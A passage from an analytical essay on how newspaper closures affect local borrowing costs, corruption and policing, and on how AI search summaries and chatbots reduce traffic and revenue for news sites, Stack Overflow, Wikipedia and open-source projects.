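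These results count only violations that regulators caught, so a change in enforcement could explain them. Heese and colleagues found no significant change in workplace safety inspections after closures. They also found that releases of toxic chemicals rose by about 18% at the 862 facilities with data, which is useful evidence because companies have to report these releases whether or not they broke a rule. The increase in violations was concentrated at larger companies and those that local papers wrote about most, as one would expect if coverage mattered, but these results are significant only at the weak 10% level. With just 33 closures, a few unusual places could have a large influence. Some companies may have moved misconduct from plants that reporters still covered to plants they no longer covered, in which case the national total rose by less than these results suggest.

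### Corruption charges

*No News is Bad News* (Matherly and Greenwood, 2024) compared federal corruption cases in court districts before and after 65 major daily newspapers closed, using 179,367 charges against 125,094 defendants from 1996 to 2018. After a closure, charges per person rose by 6.8%, defendants by 6.0% and cases by 7.3%. The margin of error is wide, and the increase in charges could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 12%.

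Charges are an awkward measure of corruption because they depend on how much corruption there is and how much of it investigators find. A newspaper might affect both. Suppose a district has 1,000 corrupt schemes and prosecutors catch 20% of them, bringing 200 cases. After the paper closes, they bring 214.

| Share of schemes caught after the closure | Schemes that would produce 214 cases | Change in corruption |
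|---|---|---|
| 18%, because reporters no longer supply leads | 1,189 | +19% |
| 20%, as before | 1,070 | +7% |
| 21.4%, because investigators find more | 1,000 | none |

Matherly and Greenwood argue that their result is conservative, which is right if losing a paper makes corruption harder to detect. The last row gives the alternative they have to rule out. They interviewed federal prosecutors, who said that corruption was always a high priority and most cases came from the FBI and other agencies. Drug prosecutions didn't increase after closures, so prosecutors weren't becoming more aggressive in general. Sentences and fines didn't change either, which counts against the idea that prosecutors had started pursuing more trivial cases. This evidence is fairly reassuring about prosecutors, but less so about the tips that reach investigators, since a resident who can no longer call the newspaper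 might call the FBI.

Charges show no unusual trend before a newspaper closes, but they are clearly higher by the second year after the closure and keep rising, to about 20% higher by the ninth. In the 1,383 cases that Matherly and Greenwood matched to charging documents, the alleged crimes had begun an average of about nine years before the charges. So if closures tempted honest officials into crime, most of the resulting charges should come years later. The later growth fits that explanation, but the early increase probably involves many schemes that began while the paper was still publishing. Those officials may have become careless, or detection may have improved.

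Matherly and Greenwood tested whether worse candidates won office and whether officials behaved worse because reporters had stopped checking on them, but the evidence supported neither explanation. They favour a third possibility, that corrupt officials overestimate how much newspapers contribute to catching them and take more risks once the paper is gone, but they lacked the data to test it properly.

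A version of the study using Brazilian data found 13% more corruption cases in states where a daily had closed, but this is significant only at the 10% level. The US finding is also less certain than some publicity suggests. Columbia Journalism Review's *When Local Newspapers Die, Corruption Festers* (2025) says below its headline that digital sites "didn't make much of a difference", but for nonprofit newsrooms, at least, the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether they help. Their arrival was associated with 5.6% fewer charges, nearly enough to cancel the effect of a closure, but the plausible range runs from 14% fewer to 3% more.

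### Elections and police statistics

The Cincinnati Post closed in 2007, when its agreement with its larger rival, the Cincinnati Enquirer, expired. The two papers had set that date in 1977, so local politics in 2007 could not have influenced it, which makes the closure an unusually good natural experiment. The economists Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido compared places that had relied on the Post to different degrees. According to Rebuild Local News's summary of their findings, fewer candidates ran for office after the closure, incumbents became more likely to win, and turnout and campaign spending fell.

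The Post had only about 25,000 subscribers and the Enquirer was still publishing, so any effect is surprising. But one closure in one market provides few elections to compare, so the estimates can't be very precise. The turnout result also differs from that of the much larger Craigslist study, which found no clear effect. That could be because Craigslist left people with thinner newspapers, while the Post disappeared completely.

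*Newspapers as Capable Guardians?* (2026), by Hoon Ki Ha, Joshua Khavis and Jesse Norris, compares police records in counties that lost a newspaper with those in nearby counties that didn't. According to *As local newspapers disappear, police accountability suffers* (Richter, 2026), overall crime rates didn't change, but police classified significantly more rape reports as "unfounded", meaning they concluded no crime had taken place. The total number of deaths didn't change either, but officials attributed fewer to homicide and more to suicide.

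This approach is clever because it looks for changes in how officials label events when the number of events stays the same. *Newspapers as Capable Guardians?* explains that police departments gain from statistics that make them look effective, and that local papers are usually the ones that expose manipulation. The evidence for manipulation is still indirect. The researchers examined both solved and dismissed cases of rape, murder and theft, and with six independent measures there is about a 26% chance that at least one would appear significant by luck. The shift in causes of death makes luck a less likely explanation, but Richter doesn't give the size of either effect, so it's hard to judge how much they matter.

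*Who Watches the Watchmen?* finds a similar pattern in local television stations bought by Sinclair, a large broadcasting group. The stations stayed on the air, so here too a count of news outlets would have shown no change. But they covered less local crime, and police in the affected towns then solved a smaller share of violent crimes.

The findings on crime itself conflict. *Local News Deserts and Community Social Capital Erosion* (2026), which covers US counties from 1990 to 2016, reports that property crime increased after newspapers disappeared, while the police study found no change in overall crime rates. The two studies cover different places and may define a closure differently, but the conflict is a reason not to count crime among the established effects.

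### What people read instead

Li and Wagner (2026), in *Partisanship in Context*, found that people in counties without a local newspaper used less national mainstream news than people in otherwise similar counties that had one. Partisan news filled some of the gap, mainly among people who preferred liberal outlets. Among people who relied on such outlets, those without a local paper were more likely to believe false claims that favoured their own party.

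In *When newspapers go, partisanship grows and lies are believed*, Dudley (2026) describes the results as what people do when they lose their newspaper. But the study compared 2,063 news consumers living in 295 different counties, and didn't follow anyone through the loss of a newspaper. Matching can only account for differences the researchers thought to measure, and places that could never support a newspaper may differ in other ways from places that still do.

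Partisan national news can't replace a reporter at the council meeting. In a Medill survey described in beSpacific's *With no local news, those in news deserts turn to social media*, 51% of daily news consumers in news deserts said they learned about local events from sources such as social media groups, influencers, friends and family. Without the same figure for places that have a newspaper, we can't tell whether closures caused this habit. Neighbours in a Facebook group can quickly report a burst water main, but they are much less likely to read the city's payroll.

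### Weaknesses the studies share

Gao and colleagues found that counties that lost a daily newspaper had slightly higher incomes than counties that didn't ($35,210 per person against $33,440) and slightly faster growth in population and jobs. The common suspicion that newspapers close in declining towns is therefore only partly justified. These averages can still hide local changes, such as the departure of a large employer that was also the paper's main advertiser. They also cover only dailies, and only up to 2015, and the small weeklies now closing in rural counties may well be in places with worse prospects.

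Publication bias is harder to deal with. Journals prefer striking results, so a study showing that nothing happened when a newspaper closed would be difficult to publish. This is a minor worry for the bond result, which is more than four times its standard error, when the usual threshold is about two. The corruption estimates are closer to that threshold, at 2.4 to 2.9 times their standard errors. Selective publication tends to fill a literature with results that barely pass the threshold, and those are also the most likely to shrink when someone repeats the work.

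Researchers have also tested the same few hundred closures against one outcome after another. Rebuild Local News cites further studies linking closures to costlier bank loans, discrimination in mortgage lending, misconduct by financial advisers, departing institutional investors and worse investment decisions by suppliers. These findings strengthen each other if they are all real, but the studies are not independent tests, because an unnoticed peculiarity of the counties that lost newspapers would affect every one of them.

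The best-supported conclusion is that losing a daily newspaper makes local government somewhat more expensive and probably more corrupt. The average effects are modest, with interest rates on local government borrowing rising by a few hundredths of a percentage point and corruption charges by several percent. These averages could include many places where nothing changed and a few with scandals like Bell's.

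### The $1.1 billion estimate

People now cite a much larger number in debates about public support for news. It comes from *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, which the advocacy group Rebuild Local News published in 2026. Dermot Murphy, one of the economists behind the bond study, co-wrote it. It extrapolates from that study and contains no new measurement of the effects of closures.

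The calculation starts with an interest premium. Rebuild Local News assumes 5 basis points for general obligation bonds, which it takes to be 40% of borrowing, and 11 for revenue bonds, the other 60%:

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 11 = 8.6 basis points.

It then estimates how much debt the premium applies to, state by state. Colorado is its worked example.

| Step | Colorado |
|---|---|
| Municipal bonds issued in 2025 | $13.89 billion |
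| 31.5% of residents live in counties without a newspaper in the data | $4.38 billion |
| Bonds last about 11 years, so 11 years' worth is outstanding | $48.2 billion |
| Extra interest at 8.6 basis points | $41.5 million a year |

Adding up the states gives $1.1 billion a year, or $38 for each household in the affected counties.

The premium is too high. The bond study found an increase of 2.1 points for general obligation bonds, which could easily be zero. Setting that increase to zero reduces the national total to about $840 million, and using the study's 5.5-point average for all bonds reduces the total to about $700 million.

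The choice of counties is a bigger problem. Rebuild Local News applies the premium to about 2,000 counties that it calls news deserts, while Medill, which also counts weeklies and other local outlets, found 238 in 2026. The larger figure comes from the bond study's list of newspapers, which covers only dailies. In that study, 1,863 counties had no daily at any time between 1996 and 2015, and Gao and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. So more than nine-tenths of the counties in the estimate had no daily to lose in those years. The study measured what happens when a daily disappears, so it can't show that a county without one would borrow more cheaply if it had one. The estimate also assumes that these counties borrow as much per person as the rest of their state, which seems doubtful for rural places without a large airport or hospital.

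Rebuild Local News calls its figure a lower bound because it leaves out corruption, higher taxes and the effects of papers that survive with too few reporters. These are real omissions, but they don't correct the errors that make the figure too high. The group does acknowledge that newer digital outlets may be doing some of the monitoring that dailies used to do, in which case the figure would be an overestimate.

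It also calculates that 15,000 reporters, at $60,000 each, would cost $900 million a year and return 22% if they eliminated the whole premium. But a single county with $100 million of debt would save only $55,000 a year if its interest rate fell by 5.5 basis points, which is not quite enough to pay one reporter. The case for hiring one would have to rest partly on benefits other than lower interest rates.

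The return also depends on whether new reporters can reverse the damage. The bond study has some evidence on this from 42 counties where the number of dailies increased. Yields there fell by one basis point, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Gao and colleagues weren't surprised, because the new papers were small, while many of those that closed had covered their area for decades.

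## Is AI now doing to newsrooms what online classified advertising did?

AI search is probably taking readers and some advertising revenue from newspapers, but it explains few of the closures of 2025 and 2026. It seems to matter more at the large chains, whose websites rely on visitors from Google.

AI search summaries may be reducing newspapers' income by answering readers' questions before they reach the papers' websites. Suppose a town raises its water bills, and a local newspaper reporter who attended the council meeting writes an article explaining why. A resident later asks Google about the increase. Since May 2024, Google has answered many questions with an AI Overview, a short summary written by its Gemini model from web pages and shown above the ordinary links. The resident reads the summary and doesn't click through to the article. The paper loses the advertising income from that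 visit and a chance to sell a subscription. If enough readers do the same, the paper cuts reporters and may have no one to cover the next increase.

Craigslist took a newspaper's classified revenue but left most of its readers, who still had to go to the paper for local news. AI answers can take the readers too, using the paper's own work. As with Craigslist, the lost revenue can come from something unrelated to the reporting it paid for. If recipes and football schedules bring in most of a paper's search visitors, AI answers on those topics can leave the paper without the money to cover the local council.

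### Clicks

The best evidence that AI Overviews reduce clicks is a randomised field experiment in which they cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) summarises the experiment and reports that users were no more satisfied with AI Overviews than without them. Craigslist, by contrast, matched landlords with tenants better than newspapers had.

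Xu and her colleagues' own contribution was to measure how often the summaries appear. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. If the 38% reduction applies whenever an Overview appears, the average loss of clicks is

all searches: 0.137 × 0.38 = 5.2%

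questions: 0.647 × 0.38 = 24.6%.

The damage therefore depends heavily on what a site's readers search for. Trending searches may not be typical, and this calculation leaves out people who ask a chatbot instead of using Google. Google's AI Overviews appeared less often on politically sensitive topics, which may protect some council coverage but not recipes. At least half of the pages the Overviews cited carried display advertising, so a lost click often costs the publisher money. Google's own search ads still appeared alongside the Overviews.

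Publishers' complaints about Google sometimes mix AI with older problems. *Manchester Evening News editor says Google AI summaries hurt local journalism* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the editor, Sarah Lester, objects to Google writing AI summaries from the paper's stories. But her most striking example concerns ordinary search. The paper had 28 journalists covering an attack on a Manchester synagogue, and its stories appeared on page eight of the results, behind international outlets carrying agency copy. Google later apologised. That ranking would have hurt the paper even without AI Overviews.

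### Visits

*Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026), an Axios article, reports that US traffic to leading news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. It uses estimates from the analytics company Similarweb for roughly 100 sites, according to *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The figures may be averages per day or per site. They are unlikely to be monthly totals, since CNN alone had 48.4 million visits from search in July 2026. A bigger problem is that the comparison starts in the month of a US presidential election, when people read far more news than usual.

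*Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a separate analysis, which found that traffic to the 50 largest US news sites was 37% below its July 2024 level and that CNN's visits from search had fallen by 61%. But July 2024 was an unusually eventful month for news, with an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race.

Local newspapers have lost even more web traffic. Medill found a 50% drop, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), and it took four years, according to 久遠's Japanese trade article *米国のニュース砂漠、1年で26郡増加で238郡に 新聞170紙が閉鎖・統合* (2026). A year earlier, Medill had reported a fall of more than 45% over four years at the 100 largest newspapers, with growth at only 11 of them, as Kennedy noted. Roughly three of those four years came before AI Overviews existed,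 so something other than AI Overviews caused most of the loss, unless most of it came in the final year.

One exception is the Cornell Daily Sun, a student newspaper whose traffic rose by almost 500% in September 2026, according to *Traffic is declining for local newspapers* (Culpepper, 2026).

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) separates visits that come through search from direct visits, in which people type a site's address or use a bookmark, for 30 large sites such as CNN, The New York Times and ESPN. Total visits dropped modestly in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Until May 2024, the decline was concentrated in direct visits, while search visits held steady. After that, both fell.

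This timing fits with AI Overviews reducing search visits, although Google also changed its ranking algorithm in August 2024 and the two effects are hard to tell apart. AI Overviews can't have caused the earlier fall in direct visits. Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* that publishers had been losing habitual readers for some time and that AI isn't the root cause. Data from the trade publication Press Gazette give this some support. In July 2026 most large publishers still got their visitors from much the same mix of sources as before, and the direct share had risen at only 11 of the 20 largest sites. If only search visits were shrinking, that share should have risen at nearly all of them.

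AI could also be reducing direct visits to news sites. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the morning's news may no longer open CNN, and a publisher's traffic data won't show why. On average, chatbots send the 50 biggest US news sites just 0.4% of their visits, and only Reuters and The Hill get more than 1% that way.

Some descriptions of the decline are exaggerated. CNN still gets more than a million search visits a day, but VandeHei (2026) writes in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* that Google has "basically stopped sending people to websites", including Axios, which he co-founded.

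### Blocking the crawlers

Publishers can ask AI companies not to copy their pages by listing the companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) in a file called robots.txt. About three-quarters of the publishers in Zhao and Berman's main sample did so from mid-2023 onward. The two economists compared these sites with others that had not yet blocked the crawlers or never did, and estimated that blocking reduced visits by about 7% in the first six weeks.

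The estimate was similar in three sets of traffic data but statistically significant at the usual 5% level in only one. After about 20 weeks, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Sites ranked 101st to 500th showed no decline, and most local papers are much smaller than CNN.

Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned publishers that blocked AI crawlers less, so fewer people thought of visiting them. That effect would be surprisingly quick, because blocking a crawler that gathers training data doesn't change existing models, and chatbots were still a minor source of news in 2023. There is no sign here that blocking brings readers back, but the evidence that it drives them away is also fairly weak.

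### Revenue

So far, publishers' income has fallen by much less than their traffic. *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026) reports results for Ziff Davis, which owns technology sites such as CNET, and for USA TODAY Co., the newspaper chain formerly called Gannett. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) reports figures from a staff meeting at McClatchy, which publishes 29 daily papers.

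| Change over a year, to autumn 2026 | Audience | Income or customers |
|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis | Google referrals down 37% | Advertising and performance marketing revenue down 7.7% |
| USA TODAY Co. | Monthly unique visitors down 14% | Total revenue down 7.4% |
| McClatchy | Unique visitors down 39% | Paid digital subscribers down 17% |

Visitors from search bring the lowest advertising rates, according to Mike Reed, chief executive of USA TODAY Co. The company's results allow a rough estimate of how much revenue it lost with its search traffic. Advertising revenue that depends on search visitors fell by 32% to about $100 million a year, which implies it had been about $147 million. That is a loss of about $12 million a quarter. Total quarterly revenue fell by $42 million, from about $561 million to $519 million.

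Search-dependent advertising therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the lost revenue. Even that is too much to attribute to AI, because the company also blamed the loss of an advertising partner and a Google policy against sites that interfere with the browser's back button. But the estimate leaves out subscriptions the company would have sold to people who no longer visit.

The timing of national revenue trends does not fit the AI explanation well. Traffic was already falling in 2025, but newspaper advertising grew by 5.7% that year, to $8.2 billion, according to figures from the advertising company WPP Media cited in a column by Dudley (2026). *Local Media Industry Looks to Optimize Cross-Platform Ad Growth in 2026* (Local Media Consortium, 2026) reports an industry-group survey in which 72% of local publishers said their digital revenue had risen or held steady in 2025. The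 2026 company results are worse, however, and Ziff Davis's loss of Google referrals grew from about 23% in one year to 37% in the next, so the effect on revenue may be delayed.

### Newsroom jobs

Zhao and Berman also counted publishers' job advertisements. Hiring of all kinds slowed after the pandemic, but advertisements for writers, editors and similar staff fell more gradually than the rest, and their share of the total rose after ChatGPT's release. So these publishers weren't singling out editorial jobs for cuts. But job advertisements don't show layoffs, and we can't infer much about a daily newspaper with three reporters from publishers like ESPN.

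The newspaper chain McClatchy dismissed more than 90 journalists in September 2026, at papers including the Miami Herald and The Kansas City Star. An anonymous insider told The New York Times that the cuts were not about AI but about "business performance in some areas". This suggests that AI hadn't taken over the journalists' work, but it doesn't rule out that AI hurt the business by drawing visitors away from the papers' websites.

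Newspaper companies faced other pressures too. McClatchy has heavy debts and has cut costs aggressively since a hedge fund bought it in 2020. Dick Tofel, a consultant who co-founded the investigative outlet ProPublica, told the Medill Local News Initiative that city papers owned by financial firms are heading out of business because of how their owners run them. USA TODAY Co. is cutting $100 million from its annual costs, about twice what it has lost in search-dependent advertising.

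### Why papers closed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the papers that closed were small, and their problems came mainly from print. Newsprint prices rose nearly 18% in a year, about five times general inflation, partly because US mills closed or switched to other products. By April 2026 only one US producer remained. Fuel prices also rose. Some owners retired and couldn't find a buyer, while others merged their papers. Paddock Publications closed more than a dozen papers in June, which helps explain why Illinois lost more than any other state.

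Print advertising fell at the same time. WPP forecast that US newspapers' print advertising revenue would fall by 45.3% in 2026, a loss of almost $500 million, to $594 million. It expected their digital advertising revenue to grow by 1.5%, or about $100 million. Print circulation is also falling. Only one of the 50 largest audited US papers increased its print circulation in the year to March 2026, according to *US newspaper circulations 2026* (Brooker, 2026).

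It is hard to blame AI for many of these closures, because a weekly that depends on print advertisements from local shops presumably has little search traffic to lose. AI may have contributed indirectly by discouraging potential new owners. Anyone considering buying a weekly in 2026 has to consider whether its website could ever replace its print income, and AI search makes that less likely.

AI search probably explains a minority of the chains' lost revenue so far, but a growing one. No estimate of its effect is as good as the one for Craigslist, which opened city by city, so researchers could compare affected papers with unaffected ones. AI Overviews reached the whole country within months. Researchers could still compare papers that relied heavily on search with papers that didn't, much as Djourelova and colleagues compared papers with and without a classified manager. Google's algorithm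 change would complicate the comparison because it would also have affected the papers that relied on search.

AI can't cost newspapers as much money as online classified advertising did. Their annual classified revenue fell by $14 billion between 2000 and 2010, and WPP expected all their advertising in 2026 to be worth only $7.8 billion. But a smaller loss can do as much damage now, because most newsrooms have already made the easier cuts.

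### What AI can do for local reporting

AI could also make local reporting much cheaper. Many councils publish their agendas, budgets and video recordings. Software can transcribe a three-hour meeting in minutes, find every mention of a contractor, and compare this year's budget with last year's. The Southern Illinoisan could monitor dozens of councils whose meetings its three news reporters will never attend. A payroll like the one in Bell, California, is even easier to check, since a computer can compare a city manager's salary with those in similar towns.

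This works only for what officials record and release. Councillors can settle a matter privately before the meeting, and then the transcript will show only a short vote. If a city refuses to release its payroll, AI can draft the request and even the legal complaint, but a person or an organisation has to bring the case and pay for it. An employee who suspects theft also needs someone to trust. Many US states let journalists protect the identity of their sources, but it is far from clear that this protection would cover someone who confided in a chatbot.

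| Task | What AI can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Routine council meeting | Transcribe it, summarise it and flag unusual votes | Asking councillors to explain a vote |
| Budget or payroll | Compare years and towns, and find outliers | Suing if the city withholds the figures |
| Tip from an employee | Check the claim against documents | Earning the employee's trust and protecting their identity |
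| Sudden event | Collect official statements and posts | Being there and talking to witnesses |

Accuracy is another limit. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and a further 7.0% had no support in the text the researchers could retrieve. At those rates, a 20-claim summary of a council meeting would have about one claim that conflicted with its source and one or two more without support. The reliability of the source made little difference, so an accurate transcript wouldn't guarantee an accurate summary.

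A newsroom could do better by using a stronger model than the one behind a free search feature and having an editor check the output. But checking takes time, which reduces the saving. Checking also matters more in a town with one news outlet, because no competitor will correct a false statement about the mayor.

*The Medill Survey 2026* (Edgerly and Franklin, 2026) found that people in the Chicago area were still strongly interested in local news but distrusted news made with AI. Edgerly and Franklin warn publishers against treating AI as an easy way to gather news more cheaply.

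Even modest AI monitoring might restrain officials who knew about it. Matherly and Greenwood's preferred explanation for their corruption results was that officials overestimate how much newspapers help to catch them. If so, a council that knew software was checking every transcript might behave better, even if the software rarely found anything. But nobody has tested this, and officials may soon learn what the software misses.

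### What publishers do with the savings

McClatchy is the clearest case of a local news company rebuilding itself around AI, and its plan includes little local news. Executives told employees in November 2026 that local journalism was no longer a viable business model. The company has launched four websites that carry AI-generated articles and sponsored content, covering true crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sports. None is about local government. McClatchy's chief operating officer said the wider AI programme would "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat". Kristine Sherred, a reporter who chairs the union for several of the company's Washington State papers, told Keierleber that employees came away thinking "it wasn't about news".

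One would expect this if AI lowers the cost of everything a publisher makes. Council coverage gets cheaper, but so do articles about camping, which more people may want to read.

The politics desk from the Craigslist example shows how two effects of AI work against each other. Without the classifieds, each of its 2,000 readers brought in $30 from subscriptions and $80 from advertising.

| Illustrative politics desk | Cost | Income | Result |
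|---|---|---|---|
| After losing the classifieds | $300,000 | $220,000 | −$80,000 |
| AI cuts the cost by 30% | $210,000 | $220,000 | +$10,000 |
| AI answers also take 10% of advertising | $210,000 | $204,000 | −$6,000 |

In this example, AI makes the desk profitable, but a small loss of advertising then makes it unprofitable again. A desk with lower costs would stay profitable after a larger loss, but the owner would still drop it if the same money could earn more elsewhere.

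### Who would pay for AI reporting?

Readers would be the obvious customers, but fewer than one in five Americans pay for news. Readers would have even less reason to pay for summaries of public meetings, because another AI system could summarise those summaries and give the results away. Licensing payments from AI companies could recover some of the money, but the companies have little reason to pay much for one small town's news.

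Other businesses could in principle subsidize reporting, as car advertisements once did. McClatchy's Trend Hunter, the business behind its four new sites, sells rosemary hair oil for $33.91 a bottle, and the profit could pay for a council reporter. But advertising supported news partly because people bought the paper for its news and saw the advertisements while reading it. Someone buying hair oil doesn't care whether the seller has a reporter at city hall, so paying for one would be a donation by the owner.

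Donors already pay for some local reporting. A $100,000 grant helped launch Southern Illinois Source, a nonprofit that will use students and freelancers to cover the region's news deserts. With AI, such a grant would pay for more reporting. Councils could also pay for reporters to monitor them, but they could then cancel the funding after an embarrassing story.

The public benefit of a reporter could easily exceed the cost. A county with $100 million of debt would save $55,000 a year if its interest rate fell by 5.5 basis points, and one reporter costs slightly more than that. If AI let the reporter watch five such counties, the saving could reach $275,000 a year, assuming that new coverage can bring interest rates back down. The publisher couldn't collect any of it, because taxpayers would benefit whether or not they subscribed.

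Some people would pay for the information itself. Property developers want to know about zoning votes, and investors want to know which counties are in financial trouble. AI makes it cheap to sell them alerts from thousands of meetings. The seller might publish the rest of what it found, and the public would again get its monitoring as a byproduct. But these customers pay to know things before other people do, so they would prefer that the seller keep the most useful findings private.

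## What happens to shared knowledge when workers ask AI instead of each other?

A programmer whose website crashes after a software update can post the error message on Stack Overflow, a free question-and-answer site for programmers. Someone who has seen the same error replies with a fix. The programmer only wanted a working website, but the exchange stays online, and thousands of people with the same problem may find it over the following years. The site has built up roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers this way, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

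If the programmer asks an AI chatbot instead, the website may be working again sooner, but other people can't read the conversation. Asking in public was a case of joint production, because the same effort produced both a private fix and a public record.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They had already been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, so some of that drop would have happened anyway. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) uses difference-in-differences to compare Stack Overflow with four other sites. Two are the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a similar Chinese site, because ChatGPT was not officially available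 in either country. The other two are mathematics sites, because the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at advanced mathematics.

Relative to these sites, posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% over the six months, and was down about 25% by the end of April 2023. The 25% is probably too low, since some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions and may have posted less too. The fall was larger for widely used programming languages such as Python, which ChatGPT handled best. Questions alone fell by 10% on average, a drop that was only borderline significant.

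The votes that readers gave to posts barely changed, so the posts lost to ChatGPT were apparently about as good as the rest. The loss therefore matters more than if ChatGPT had replaced only easy or repetitive questions. Experienced users also cut back more than newcomers. Posts by first-time users fell by 8%, compared with 22% for users with 11 to 100 earlier posts and 15% for those with more than 100. Experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions, perhaps because a shrinking audience made answering less rewarding.

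Other researchers disagree about who stopped posting. Burtch and colleagues, using a different method, found a sharp fall among new users. They found no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site, according to *Beyond Code* (2025). People may go to Reddit partly for the conversation, and a chatbot is a worse substitute for that than for help fixing a bug.

Some early evidence suggests that AI freed programmers to ask more original questions. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports a study by Sharma and Li of 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, the number of questions that combined topics for the first time rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month.

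That increase didn't save the site. In July 2026 Stack Overflow received just 1,442 new questions of any kind.

| Period | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| 2016, the peak year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Between 2016 and 2022 the number of questions fell by about 8% a year. At that rate there would have been about a million in 2025, nearly ten times the actual number. Some people blame the site's moderators instead of AI, and in one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. But the site had a reputation for hostility for years while still attracting more than 1.3 million questions annually. It seems more likely that people who disliked the hostility left once AI gave them an alternative.

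Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend their comparison to the later years, because capable models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics. No equally good comparison exists for those years, so we can't say exactly how much of the collapse AI caused, though it is hard to think of another cause big enough. The old answers are still online but will become less useful as programming tools change, and the figures don't show how many people read them.

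### Did the knowledge disappear or move?

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats, company wikis and other places that researchers can't see. The public discussion doesn't seem to have moved to GitHub, where programmers store and review code. *Coding Alone?*, a 2026 study of GitHub users, found that the link between how much people produce and how much they take part in the site's public reviews and comments has weakened.

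Some of the knowledge probably reaches the AI companies. Data Leverage Short Posts describes the leading models as a "quasi-public good", a pool of knowledge that more and more workers contribute to but private companies manage. If a company trains its next model on the programmer's conversation, the fix could still help thousands of people.

But the company that owns the model decides who can use it and what it costs, whereas anyone could read Stack Overflow or train a rival model on it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that exclusive access to its users' conversations also gives a company an advantage over new competitors. So even if no knowledge disappears, some of it stops being a public good.

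### Wikipedia

Google's AI Overviews often draw on Wikipedia and can make a visit to it unnecessary. Wikipedia has no advertising revenue to lose, but its volunteer editors come from its readers, and earlier research suggests that a larger audience encourages them to write.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions. After Google introduced AI Overviews to all US users in May 2024, visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. The percentage drop was probably larger for searches that produced an Overview, because these averages include many readers outside the United States and many searches that produced none.

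An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, estimated the loss at about 15%. It measured all page views instead of visits from search engines, and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese.

| Average daily views per article | Before | After | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
| The four other languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −13.5% |

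The earlier version compared the number of views lost. English articles lost 221 more views a day than the others, which is 15% of 1,458. But English articles started with almost ten times as many views, so they would have lost far more even if every language had shrunk by the same percentage. In percentage terms, English articles lost only about 4% more than the others. The newer version compares percentages, so its estimate of about 5% is more believable.

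The estimated loss still depends on which language is used for comparison. The newer method gives a loss of 16.5% against Japanese articles, although Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put less weight on this result because the readership is less similar and the period is shorter. The German and French results also depend on how well those editions show what would have happened without Overviews. The loss remains statistically clear if unrelated changes after the launch were up to 40% as large as the biggest change before it in the German comparison, or 35% in the French one, but larger changes could account for it.

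The study didn't measure whether fewer visits led to fewer edits, which is what matters for the future of the encyclopedia.

### Software that depends on visits to its instructions

Tailwind CSS is a free toolkit for designing web pages. The company behind it sells paid extras, which programmers discover when they visit its website to read the instructions. AI coding tools can supply the same information, so programmers who use them have less reason to visit. Tailwind's founder, Adam Wathan, reported in 2026 that the toolkit was more popular than ever, but that visits to the instructions had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. The company laid off staff that year.

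This is a cross-subsidy like the one that paid for newspapers. But revenue fell by twice as much as visits, so the drop in visits probably explains only part of the lost revenue. AI can also produce the kind of page designs that Tailwind sells.

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models what happens to open-source software, which anyone can use and modify for free, if it becomes common for users to go through AI tools instead of dealing with developers directly. In the model, developers share their work because direct users bring them income or recognition, and they get neither from users who go through AI. AI also makes new software easier to build, which encourages developers, so whether they share more or less depends on which effect is stronger.

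Suppose 70% of use goes through AI. Developers' reward per user then falls by 70%, while the cost of building software falls by only about 12%. To keep as many developers starting projects as before, the reward could fall to no less than

(1 − v)^ω = 0.3^0.1 = 0.89

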